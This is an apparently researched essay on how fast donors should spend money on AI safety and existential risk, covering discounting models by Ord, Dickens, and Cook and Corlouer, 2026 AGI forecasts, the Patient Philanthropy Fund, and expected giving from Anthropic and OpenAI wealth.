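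A high estimate of existential risk also isn't enough to show that a donor should give now. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about the risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity can expect to survive nine more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to ten. If the risk is 1% in every century, removing this century's risk would raise the expected number from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century. Pessimism makes present work far more valuable only if the risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level. A donor who gives quickly because of extinction risk therefore needs some reason to expect that fall.

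Mogensen's reply seems to answer the argument from starting odds, at least for anyone who takes extinction this century seriously. The argument from growing knowledge is harder to dismiss, because people understand AI and pandemics much better than they did in 1970. But it supports waiting only while donors can still act on what they learn. Two more centuries of moral progress can't help a donor prepare for a decisive event that may come within twenty years. MacAskill later became interested in saving for an intelligence explosion, but that involves waiting years rather than centuries.

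### How the answer changes the advice

The formula can include a steady change in how much good a given budget does. A yearly fall of 2% is equivalent to adding 2 percentage points to δ, and a yearly rise of 2% is equivalent to subtracting 2. The table keeps the 5% return and 1% discount rate from the earlier example.

| Change in the good a given budget does | Best yearly spending rate if η = 1 | Best yearly spending rate if η = 2 |
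|---|---|---|
| Rises 0.5% a year | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| No change | 1% | 3% |
| Falls 2% a year | 3% | 4% |
| Falls 10% a year | 11% | 8% |

A donor persuaded by MacAskill's argument from history belongs in the top row and, if η is 1, should save almost everything. If a rapid fall is coming, the same donor should give away about a tenth of the fund every year. When returns diminish faster, the best spending rate varies much less, because spending a lot in any one period becomes wasteful. So a donor who can't decide how influential the present is might learn more from studying how quickly good projects run out.

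Real changes in a donor's influence are not this smooth. Influence might rise for five years while governments decide how to handle advanced AI, and then collapse. That pattern favours saving until just before the collapse, if the donor can recognise the moment and still find good projects to fund.

### Work that is worth more early

Some grants are themselves investments, which changes the choice between giving and investing. In 2014, Ord examined this for people's work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He considered five effects, some of which favour earlier work and others later work.

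One reason to wait is nearsightedness. People understand a nearby problem better than a distant one, so detailed work is more useful close to when the problem arises. A researcher who designed safety tests in 2014 for the AI systems of 2026 would have had to guess how those systems would work, and much of the effort would probably have been wasted.

The other effects favour starting early. Course setting means choosing a direction for a whole effort. A field with ten researchers can change its research plan more easily than one with a thousand, where jobs, courses and reputations are tied to the old plan. Self-improvement helps in every later year, so learning statistics is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. Growth works in a similar way, since people who join early can recruit and train others. Work has serial depth when its steps have to happen in order. If a proof needs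 five ideas and each depends on the one before, hiring five times as many mathematicians in the last year won't produce it in time.

Ord concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade. Direct work on particular problems would become more valuable as those problems came closer.

His account gives patient donors an option besides buying shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 million training programme leads to $1.5 million worth of useful work over five years that nobody would otherwise have done. Invested at 5%, the same money would have grown to about $1.28 million. Funding the programme is then the more patient choice, even though the donor spends the money at once. Mogensen's complaint about the meaning of investment therefore matters in practice, because a donor who counts only shares and bonds as saving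 may reject the grant that would leave the field with the most resources later.

Ord's advice needs adjusting because the decade he was writing about has passed. AI safety is now shorter of senior people than of junior ones, so another programme for beginners may bring little growth, while one that trains research managers could still bring a lot. If transformative AI is close, early investments also have less time to pay off, and work on specific problems should take a larger share. Biosecurity and nuclear security may be at an earlier stage, where a few new specialists could still shape what the field works on.

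In *Broad Timelines*, Ord emphasises that nobody knows how close transformative AI is. He argues that people should plan for deep uncertainty, and that this matters even more for how they divide work among themselves than for individual choices. A single researcher may have to bet on an early or a late date, but a group of donors can pay for both urgent safety tests and a ten-year training programme while keeping some money invested.

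### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give effectively, runs the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations until an exceptional opportunity appears. That could take years, decades or even centuries. In November 2026, Founders Pledge's page for the fund reported investments of $3,249,320.

The money is mostly in a low-cost fund that tracks the world's stock markets. Founders Pledge plans to broaden the investments once the total reaches $10 million. The Founders Pledge fund will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years. Until then, Founders Pledge pays the running costs, so donors' money goes only to investments and grants. The fund is currently a special trust within the charity's British company, according to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* page.

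While it waits, the fund gives away less than 1% of its assets a year so that its managers stay in practice and build a track record. The three grants it lists total just under $10,000: $2,000 in 2023 for work on reducing existential risks, $2,600 in 2024 for British policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology, and $5,393 in 2025 to METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR's results could help the fund decide when to spend its assets.

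A five-member committee that includes Trammell, the economist Eva Vivalt and the investor Luke Ding makes that judgement. The rules set no date and no test for an exceptional opportunity, so the committee faces the difficulty that MacAskill describes. It will spend too soon if it trusts every argument that the present is decisive, but it may never spend if it distrusts them all.

A rate below 1% is also hard to justify with the single-donor formula alone. With a 5% return and an η of 2, even a donor who doesn't discount the future should give away 2.5% a year. The fund's rule makes sense if returns diminish slowly, if a much better time is coming, or if other donors are spending too fast. The last reason seems the most natural for such a small fund, because larger donors already pay for the work it would support today.

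Very few people have given to the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Donors in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands can get tax relief. A commenter on *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* asked for it in more countries, but Founders Pledge expected too little money from elsewhere to make that a priority. With no new donations and a 5% return, the fund would need about 23 years to reach $10 million and about 70 to reach $100 million. Its capital is about 0.3% of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The rate at which Coefficient chooses to spend its donors' fortune will affect how much money remains for later far more than the fund will.

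## How fast should money be spent if transformative AI may come soon?

The standard formula without a deadline gives a best spending rate of about 1% to 3% of the fund a year. A donor who expects money to lose its use when transformative AI arrives should spend much faster. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If transformative AI is decades away, the best rate in most models is between 3% and 15% a year. If it is only a few years away, the best rate could be a quarter of the fund or more a year. All these figures depend heavily on how much good leftover money can do after transformative AI arrives.

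### Adding AI's arrival to the discount rate

The hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate for transformative AI is a constant 20% a year, so the average wait is five years, and that any money still in the fund when AI arrives does no good at all. A dollar saved for next year then has roughly a one in five chance of achieving nothing, on top of the donor's other reasons for discounting it. The donor can add the hazard rate, h, to the discount rate, and the best share of the fund to give away each year becomes

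r − (r − δ − h)/η.

With a return of 5%, a discount rate of 1% and a hazard of 20% a year, the total discount rate is 21%. The best spending rate is then 21% a year (5 + 16) when η is 1, and 13% (5 + 8) when η is 2. Without the hazard, the same donor would spend 1% a year when η is 1, and 3% when η is 2.

A fund that earns 5% a year and pays out 21% shrinks by about 16% a year. If transformative AI hasn't arrived after ten years, only about a fifth of the money is left. A donor who spends at this rate accepts that risk in order to have spent more if AI comes early.

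These rates are far too high if money is still somewhat useful after AI arrives. Suppose η is 1, the fund goes on earning 5%, and a given budget does a tenth as much good afterwards as before. The best spending rate before AI arrives then falls from 21% to 7%. If a budget does half as much good afterwards, the best rate is about 2%. If it does just as much, AI's arrival makes no difference and the best rate is 1%. The rate falls this much because a donor who discounts by only 1% a year cares about roughly a century of later spending, which can outweigh an expected five years before AI arrives even if each later year counts for much less. The formula is therefore a guide to urgency only for donors who think leftover money will be nearly worthless, and some writers deny that AI's arrival is a deadline for giving at all.

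A constant hazard rate is also unrealistic. It implies that if the expected wait for transformative AI is five years today, and five years pass without it, the expected wait will still be five years. Most forecasters think the yearly chance of its arrival will rise for a while and later fall, so a donor who follows them needs a spending schedule that changes over time.

### Dickens's model

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021), the donor Michael Dickens modelled how fast to spend money on AI safety research. In his model, all AI safety donors act together and decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend. They don't know in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If they have funded enough research when AGI arrives, they can spend whatever is left on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies and the money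 is worth nothing.

In this model, saving and investing money lets donors pay for more research later, and any surplus has value after AGI arrives. Dickens set that value equal to the logarithm of the remaining capital, so doubling the surplus adds the same amount of good whether the donors have $1 million or $1 billion left.

The best schedule depends on the median date, by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived:

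- For a median of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year.
- For a median ten years away, donors should spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI still hasn't appeared.
- For a median a hundred years away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that.

Spending falls after the median date for AGI because Dickens used a log-normal distribution for that date. The distribution has a long tail, so the longer the world goes without AGI, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be.

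The 5% ceiling is low largely because Dickens counted leftover money as valuable. In an earlier draft, he gave it no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. The best spending rates were then much higher, and under some conditions the donors spent everything they had left in a single decade. One reader preferred that version, arguing that if safe AGI leads to an astronomically good future, having slightly more money left over is trivial compared with a slightly better chance of getting there. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI, and that he had changed the model because donors with only one thing to buy will obviously spend a lot on it.

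For a longtermist, the reader's objection seems right. Dickens's result is good evidence that expecting transformative AI sooner favours spending faster, which was the question he set out to answer, but it is weak evidence that the rate should never exceed 5%. The model also uses ten-year steps, so it can't help a donor with a very short forecast choose between spending heavily this year and in five years.

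Dickens also applied the model to labour instead of money, after another reader pointed out that longtermist causes seemed shorter of staff than of funds. He supposed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that recruiting and training increased this by 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050, when there would be a 50% chance that AGI had already arrived with no research done since the plan began. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly, but the example shows how strongly a high growth rate can favour waiting in a model like this.

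### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model, built with support from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. Leftover money has no value, which fits Cook's guess in a forum comment that the most likely outcome of AGI is that humanity dies out or loses control of its future.

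#### From money to a chance of success

The funder starts in 2022 with capital M of $4 billion. Capital grows with investment returns and new donors, and shrinks with spending on research (x) and on influence (y):

yearly change in M = rM − x − y.

Cook, who chose the inputs, started r at 20% a year because the wealth of effective altruists had recently grown that fast, and assumed it would gradually fall to 8.5%.

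Research R covers knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems that the funder can use. With Cook's inputs, it changes by

x^0.3 − 0.03R

each year. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research. The second term means that 3% of the existing stock becomes obsolete every year.

Influence I is the funder's ability to affect how companies and governments develop AGI. It changes by

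c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

Doubling the budget for influence buys only 15% more new influence. A funder who already has influence gains more per dollar, because trust and reputation help. But half of that influence fades in under three years, much faster than research does. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for the attention of AI developers. The factor c represents this effect. Cook set c at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and expected it to end at 0.02, when influence would cost fifty times as much as in 2015.

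The model then combines research and influence into one measure of preparedness. The two can partly replace each other, but even an excellent safety method achieves little if no developer will use it. The chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Cook set this chance at 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022, or 25% in an easier version of the problem and 4% in a harder one.

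Finally, the model multiplies the chance of success at each possible date by the probability that AGI arrives then, applies a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes, and adds up the results. A computer searches for the spending schedule that maximizes this total.

The S-shaped curve explains some results that the simple formula can't produce. A funder on the flat lower part gains little from the next dollar, so saving until it can reach the steep part can be better. A richer funder can spend enough to reach the steep part immediately. Cook and Corlouer found that the best spending rate was much higher with ten times the baseline starting capital than with a tenth of it. This result became relevant within weeks, when FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had held more than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook attributed to effective altruists. Without his fortune, the 15% share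 that Cook assumed for AI safety comes to about $2.3 billion. The collapse therefore left less money to spend and probably lowered the best rate of spending it.

#### The advice

The table shows the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer's funder should have spent each year between 2022 and 2030. The brackets show how much better the best schedule was than spending a constant 4% a year.

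| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% to 6.5% (2% better) |

"Better" here means a proportional rise in the discounted chance of success, so a 15% gain would turn a 30% chance into 34.5%. The paper's text sometimes gives higher figures than its table, including a gain of around 30% in the middle case. The gain was usually between 5% and 15% compared with a funder who spends only each year's investment growth.

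Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI safety, and in some cases up to 35%. They put the actual rate at no more than 3%. They calculated a rate of at most 2.6% for Open Philanthropy, by comparing its $80 million of AI grants in 2021 with a sixth of its $17.8 billion, and at most 1.9% for the FTX Future Fund.

The gains in the table vary much more than the headline advice suggests. If AGI is close and the problem isn't too hard, spending too slowly loses much of the available benefit. If AGI is distant and the problem is hard, spending a constant 4% is almost as good as the best schedule.

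Many of the inputs are guesses. Cook said he had spent at least five minutes on each of the model's around 40 adjustable values, and sometimes no more. He later ran a simulation that drew nearly all of them at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best fixed spending rate was then 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. These rates are near the bottom of the range of 5% to 35%. The simulation used few samples, but it is a better guide than the table for someone unsure about most of the inputs.

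#### A late warning

The model can also include a "fire alarm", Cook and Corlouer's term for a moment shortly before AGI when the funder learns exactly when it will arrive. If the funder could then spend 10% of the remaining money over six months, the discounted chance of success was 36% higher than without a warning. If the funder had a year's notice and could spend 20%, it was 56% higher.

Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning raised the best rate of spending before the warning. One likely reason is that Cook expected late funding alone to produce very little research. Doubling the late research budget produces only about 3.5% more research, perhaps because only a few people inside one AI company could do the work. However, late work is more productive when more research has already been done. In this model, a warning is therefore most useful to a funder who has already paid for people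 and plans.

### Objections to the model

An economist who had studied the timing of donations as a game between donors thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was largely right, but that its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One mistake was that the comparison between early and late spending depends on the unit of money, because the exponent for research is 0.3 before a warning and 0.05 after it. If a funder spends $100 million on research and the model counts money in millions, spending after the warning produces about a third as much new research as spending before it. If the model counts in single dollars, late spending produces only 1% as much as early spending, and if it counts in billions, late spending produces 78% more.

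Cook replied that the main results assume no warning and so avoid this problem. That is true of the table, and the later simulation used the same exponents before and after a warning. But the estimated gains of 36% and 56% from a warning depend on the mismatched exponents, so they are unreliable. Cook also said he hadn't yet worked through the economist's other criticisms.

The economist also questioned the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the money has to consider how other donors will react, which quickly makes a model with many realistic details too hard to solve. Cook had begun the project with research on how AI might cause suffering on a vast scale in mind, a field with roughly one large funder. He thought the assumption worked well enough for AI safety because its donors share a goal, and he doubted that their spending much affected how hard AI companies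 work on safety themselves.

His first point is fairly convincing because Coefficient Giving accounts for a large share of the field's money. But the advice then applies to the field's total spending rather than to each donor's, so a small donor's best choice still depends on how fast the largest funder is spending.

Other readers found the recommended rates hard to believe. One wondered whether funders already supported every project that seemed worthwhile, and whether much faster spending would give effective altruism a reputation for waste. Cook suggested that the disagreement was about how quickly returns diminish. In the model, there is always another project slightly less good than the last, but these readers thought extra spending might achieve nothing or even do harm. That doubt was reasonable in 2022 but is less persuasive for technical AI safety now, since Coefficient Giving has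 reported a shortage of funding and skilled people rather than of promising research directions.

#### Peak spending after the most likely date

Cook and Corlouer also built a second model, in which the community has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust. It can use up this stock on direct work that soon loses its value, such as applying safety methods to current AI systems or asking developers for favours. The community should at first use no more than about 3% of its stock a year under the 2040 and 2050 forecasts, and 5% to 10% under the 2030 forecast.

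In every case, the heaviest use came after the most likely date for AGI. One reader thought this was so counterintuitive that it might count against the whole model. Cook and Corlouer's explanation is that waiting is worthwhile while the community grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls. If the stock grows by 20% a year and that chance falls by 5%, a year's delay can do more good than harm.

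The result is also less strange than it sounds, because in a forecast with a long tail, the most likely single year comes well before the median. For a log-normal forecast with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060, the dates behind their 2040 case, the most likely year is about 2027. A community that made its greatest effort in 2027 would be unprepared in most of the futures it thought possible. The assumed growth rate is a more serious weakness. Cook assumed the stock would grow by 40% a year at first and 20% in the long run, but few movements have grown that fast for decades.

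### How much is it worth to know the date?

In *How important are accurate AI timelines*, a December 2022 follow-up, Cook asked how much a funder gains by correcting a wrong forecast. He compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. According to his summary, a funder who moves from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and changes the spending schedule to match, raises the discounted chance of success by 40%. Moving in the opposite direction raises it by 20%.

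The two figures seem to be swapped. In Cook's worked example, the discounted chance rises by 20% (from 0.178 to 0.213) when a funder moves from the medium forecast to the short one, and by 35% (from 0.127 to 0.172) when a funder moves from the short forecast to the medium one. This fits his discussion, where he writes that a correction helps most when a funder is very confident in short timelines but mistaken.

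In this model, overconfidence that AGI is near is a more expensive error than overconfidence that it is far off. A funder who wrongly expects AGI next year may spend almost everything and have little left for the following decade. One who wrongly expects it in twenty years will have spent too little, but still has most of the money and can spend faster after discovering the mistake.

When a funder's confidence in the short forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, revising its spending schedule brought almost no benefit. Even after a change from 40% to 60%, the benefit was very small. Donors therefore don't need to revise their plans after every new forecast. Research on timelines is most useful to a funder who holds an extreme view and might change it.

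Donors who are unsure when transformative AI will come have to choose which future to prepare for. *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, an older report, argues that people may invest too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are unlikely, because there will be no later chance to deal with them. By contrast, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* suggests that people preparing for later AI may each achieve more, because they have more time to increase their resources and work out what to do. Both arguments could be right, which is another reason to fund urgent and slower projects at the same time.

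In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, Cook applied similar reasoning to donors who fund global health and animal welfare, distinguishing fast projects, such as supplying pain relief, from slow ones, such as improving education. If a slow project's benefits stop when AGI arrives, the hazard rate acts as an extra discount on the project's expected value. A project with equal benefits in each of the next twenty years keeps about three-quarters of its expected value when the hazard rate is 3%, but only about a quarter when it is 20%. The same discount applies to a training programme for biosecurity specialists if its graduates could do nothing useful after AGI.

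### The forecasts in 2026

Recent forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because the forecasters aren't all predicting the same thing.

The shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress down. This milestone is reached roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The forecaster most optimistic about AI progress had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

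Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR was very uncertain about its estimate and wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

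Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. He uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Hassabis knows the technology unusually well, but he has acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments and the public take it more seriously.

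At the other end, a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median of 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article comparing recent predictions, notes that the panel used a demanding definition, under which the AI has to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by contrast, predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. Its publisher scored two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

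Recent evidence supports both sides. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. If Hassabis's forecast were off by the same proportion, AGI would be two to nine years away, though nobody knows whether the pattern holds over longer periods.

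Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Using data from OpenAI's own research work, he finds that the length of the tasks its AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This is better evidence about real work than a benchmark score, but it covers only a few months. It also doesn't cover Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up and which hasn't released equally detailed data.

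#### What the forecasts imply

The table gives the best spending rate for each of these dates, using the formula from the start of this section with a 5% return and a 1% discount rate. The calculation assumes a constant hazard rate that matches each median, and that money becomes useless when the predicted event happens.

| Median wait from late 2026 | Matching forecast | Yearly hazard rate | Best rate if η = 1 | Best rate if η = 2 |
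|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | AI Futures Project | 69% | 70% | 38% |
| 2.5 years | Hassabis | 28% | 29% | 17% |
| 10 years | None of the above | 7% | 8% | 6% to 7% |
| 24 years | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 3% | 4% | 4% to 5% |

The 70% rate applies to a fund that shrinks as the donor spends, so a donor who follows it gives away about half of the original fund in the first year.

The top row is the least reliable, because donations would not become useless as soon as a superhuman AI researcher appeared. Governments would still be writing laws, and safety groups would still have salaries to pay. If money stays useful for another two years, the right figure for that forecast is closer to the one in the second row.

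The published models can't show how fast to spend if AGI is expected very soon. The earliest median AGI date in Cook and Corlouer's table was about eight years away when they wrote, and Dickens's 2021 model uses ten-year steps. For a median of 2050, their advice still roughly applies. Dickens recommends spending about 3% a year, and Cook and Corlouer recommend between 5% and 15%, depending on how hard it is to make AGI go well.

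Dickens returned to the question in May 2026 to decide how quickly to give away his own donor-advised fund. In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, he assumes that his money won't matter after the singularity, his term for the point when AI transforms the world, and that he wants to give the same amount every year until then. He would give 20% of his starting wealth a year if the singularity were five years away, and 10% if it were ten. Since he doesn't know which is right, he can split the fund evenly between the two plans, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

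These rates are much higher than the 5% ceiling in his 2021 model, where leftover money still had value. A donor torn between the 2026 forecasts could also use his method by dividing a fund equally between a date 2.5 years away and one 24 years away. The donor would then give about 22% of the fund a year until early 2029, and about 2% a year after that.

### How fast donors actually spend

For most funders the spending rate is hard to calculate, because outsiders know how much they give but not how much capital they have set aside for AI safety. Two small funds are exceptions. Jan Beckers's commitment to the GTR AI Safety Fund runs for three to seven years, which means spending 14% to 33% of the original sum a year. That rate suits someone who expects AGI within the decade. The Patient Philanthropy Fund's grants in 2025 were less than 0.2% of the investments it reported the following year,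 below the best rate for every forecast in the table.

Coefficient Giving matters far more, and its spending rate has almost certainly risen since 2022. If its expected $1 billion of AI commitments in 2026 were still only 3% of the money its donors intend for AI safety, they would need to have set aside over $33 billion for that cause. That is nearly twice the $17.8 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted for all of Open Philanthropy's causes. Some of the commitments cover two or three years, but even if only half of the $1 billion pays for work in 2026, a 3% rate would require almost $17 billion for AI safety.

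The current rate could be anywhere in Cook and Corlouer's recommended range, depending on how much capital is counted. A billion dollars a year is 5% of $20 billion, 12% of about $8 billion and 35% of about $3 billion, which is roughly a sixth of Open Philanthropy's capital in 2021. Cook and Corlouer were probably right at the time that the field was spending too little of its capital, but that criticism no longer clearly applies to the largest funder. A donor who expects AGI around 2050 could now reasonably think Coefficient is spending too fast, while one who agrees with Hassabis might still want it to speed up.

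## Will donations from AI company wealth end the shortage of money?

Donations from people who own shares in AI companies could multiply AI safety's budget within a few years, but little of that money has arrived, and nobody has to spend it on AI safety. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its founders, its staff and the company had promised charity and other public purposes about $250 billion at the listing price, though the founders can revoke the largest part. Still, if even a twentieth of the yearly giving some people now expect reaches AI safety, the field will probably run short of organisations and experienced staff before it runs short of money.

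### What Anthropic's founders, staff and company have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November at $83 a share, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The table values each promise at that price. The founders' figure comes from an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The other rows are based on TechCrunch's reporting, as relayed by UA.News in *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

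| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | What could stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | The founders can revoke them |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | Anthropic decides when to give, and to whom |
| Company match | 550 million | $46 billion | Employees have to give first |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Employees may not follow through |
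| **Total** | **About 3 billion** | **About $249 billion** | |

Anthropic's seven founders promised in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. Investors then valued the company at about $350 billion, and Fortune (2026) expected the pledge to yield tens of billions. Anthropic called the pledges voluntary and revocable in its listing documents, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, and the founders have set no dates and named no recipients. But they have less reason than most founders to keep their shares, because a special class of stock gives them a combined 50.1% of the votes. Each founder can keep a say in how to cast those votes after giving away 98% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing.

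The Public Benefit Fund is harder to classify. Anthropic announced in October that it would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and that the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company, so until the fund makes a grant, the shares have only moved within the company. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the fund, unlike a private foundation, does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year or file public tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's work.

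The company match is the closest of the four to a binding commitment. Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share a newer employee donates. It has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. If an employee backs out, charities therefore lose up to four times the value of the pledge.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the scheme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company has 5,300 employees, so if current staff made all the pledges, the average pledge would be nearly $9 million at the price TechCrunch used, before any match. A few hundred donors giving that much would make AI safety much less dependent on Coefficient Giving's judgement. But their money would all come from one company, so a fall in its share price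 would hurt them all at once.

### When shares can become grants

Most of these shares can't pay for anything yet. Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the day Anthropic listed and can sell another 35% after it publishes its first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. The Associated Press reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

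The largest single release of shares in the first half of 2027, up to 3 billion, comes after Anthropic's first-quarter results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. That puts it in mid-May at the latest (Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the full schedule). The founders have to wait longest and can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so their $112 billion is unlikely to produce large grants before November 2027.

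Charities may also need years to turn shares into cash. The promises cover about three times as many shares as Anthropic sold in its listing, and only about 6% of the company trades freely. A charity that sold a large holding in a few weeks would lower the price of its remaining shares. The match may take even longer to spend, because Anthropic pays it in Class N stock. The Class N shares that Anthropic sold privately at the listing can't go straight onto the public market, and matched shares may face the same limits.

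### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a stake in the company comparable in value to all the Anthropic pledges combined. It kept 26% of OpenAI in the October 2025 restructuring, a share then worth about $130 billion. At the May 2026 valuation of $850 billion, that share was worth about $220 billion. Because a charity already owns the stake, no founder can take it back.

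It is unclear how quickly the foundation will spend this money. It made $7.5 million of grants in the year before the restructuring and has pledged $1 billion for 2026 and $25 billion in the long run, according to *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*. The 2026 pledge is less than half a percent of a $220 billion stake. The law sets no minimum payout for the foundation in its present form. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out 5% a year. On $220 billion, that would be $11 billion, about six times what AI safety's main funders expect to give in 2026.

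Much of the money donated from AI company wealth will go to other causes. In May, for example, the foundation committed $250 million in response to fears that AI will concentrate wealth and power, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

### The estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known forecast of this giving in May 2026, in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. She calls it napkin math, and it has few steps:

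- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of a company valued at $850 billion, which is about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders own between 12% and 18% of a company then valued at $900 billion and have pledged 80% of their wealth. Using 13% gives about $94 billion.
- Anthropic's employees would then account for roughly $56 billion, the rest of her $370 billion total.
- If donors spend 10% of that total each year, they give away $37 billion.

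At the same 10% rate, donors would need about $1 trillion in charitable assets to reach the upper figure of $100 billion a year. With only $370 billion, they would have to spend 27% a year. Existing promises could be enough to reach the lower figure if donors gave quickly.

Anthropic's listing changed the estimate less than the company's headline value suggests. The company was worth two-thirds more in November than in Ransohoff's calculation, but the founders turned out to hold only about 9% of it, so their pledge grew by about a fifth. The total, including the employees' pledges and the match, is now about $400 billion if OpenAI's value is left unchanged. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, announced five months after Ransohoff's essay, would add some $70 billion.

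Berger had already reached a rough total of $400 billion in July, in a public conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He thought a 10% annual spending rate was "not a crazy assumption". That would mean $40 billion a year, about five times the spending of the Gates Foundation, the largest philanthropic spender in the United States. The sum would be enormous for AI safety but not for philanthropy as a whole, since it is less than a tenth of what Americans already give to charity each year.

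### Reasons to expect less

#### Rich people give slowly

Reich mainly doubts the 10% figure. He says that in the two earlier waves of American fortunes, even wealthy people under public pressure to donate gave only 1% to 1.5% a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because his seems to cover donors' whole wealth, while Ransohoff's 10% applies to money they have already earmarked for charity. But a revocable pledge of shares is closer to private wealth than to a foundation's endowment, so the historical rate is a reason to doubt that the founders will give at the 10% rate.

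Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, because a donor gets the whole tax benefit at once and can then leave the money invested indefinitely. The firms that run the funds earn fees on whatever stays in them. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, far more than the typical foundation. Reich accepts roughly that figure but points out that many accounts may still pay out nothing. He expects busy young employees to be especially tempted to put their money in these funds and decide later where to give it.

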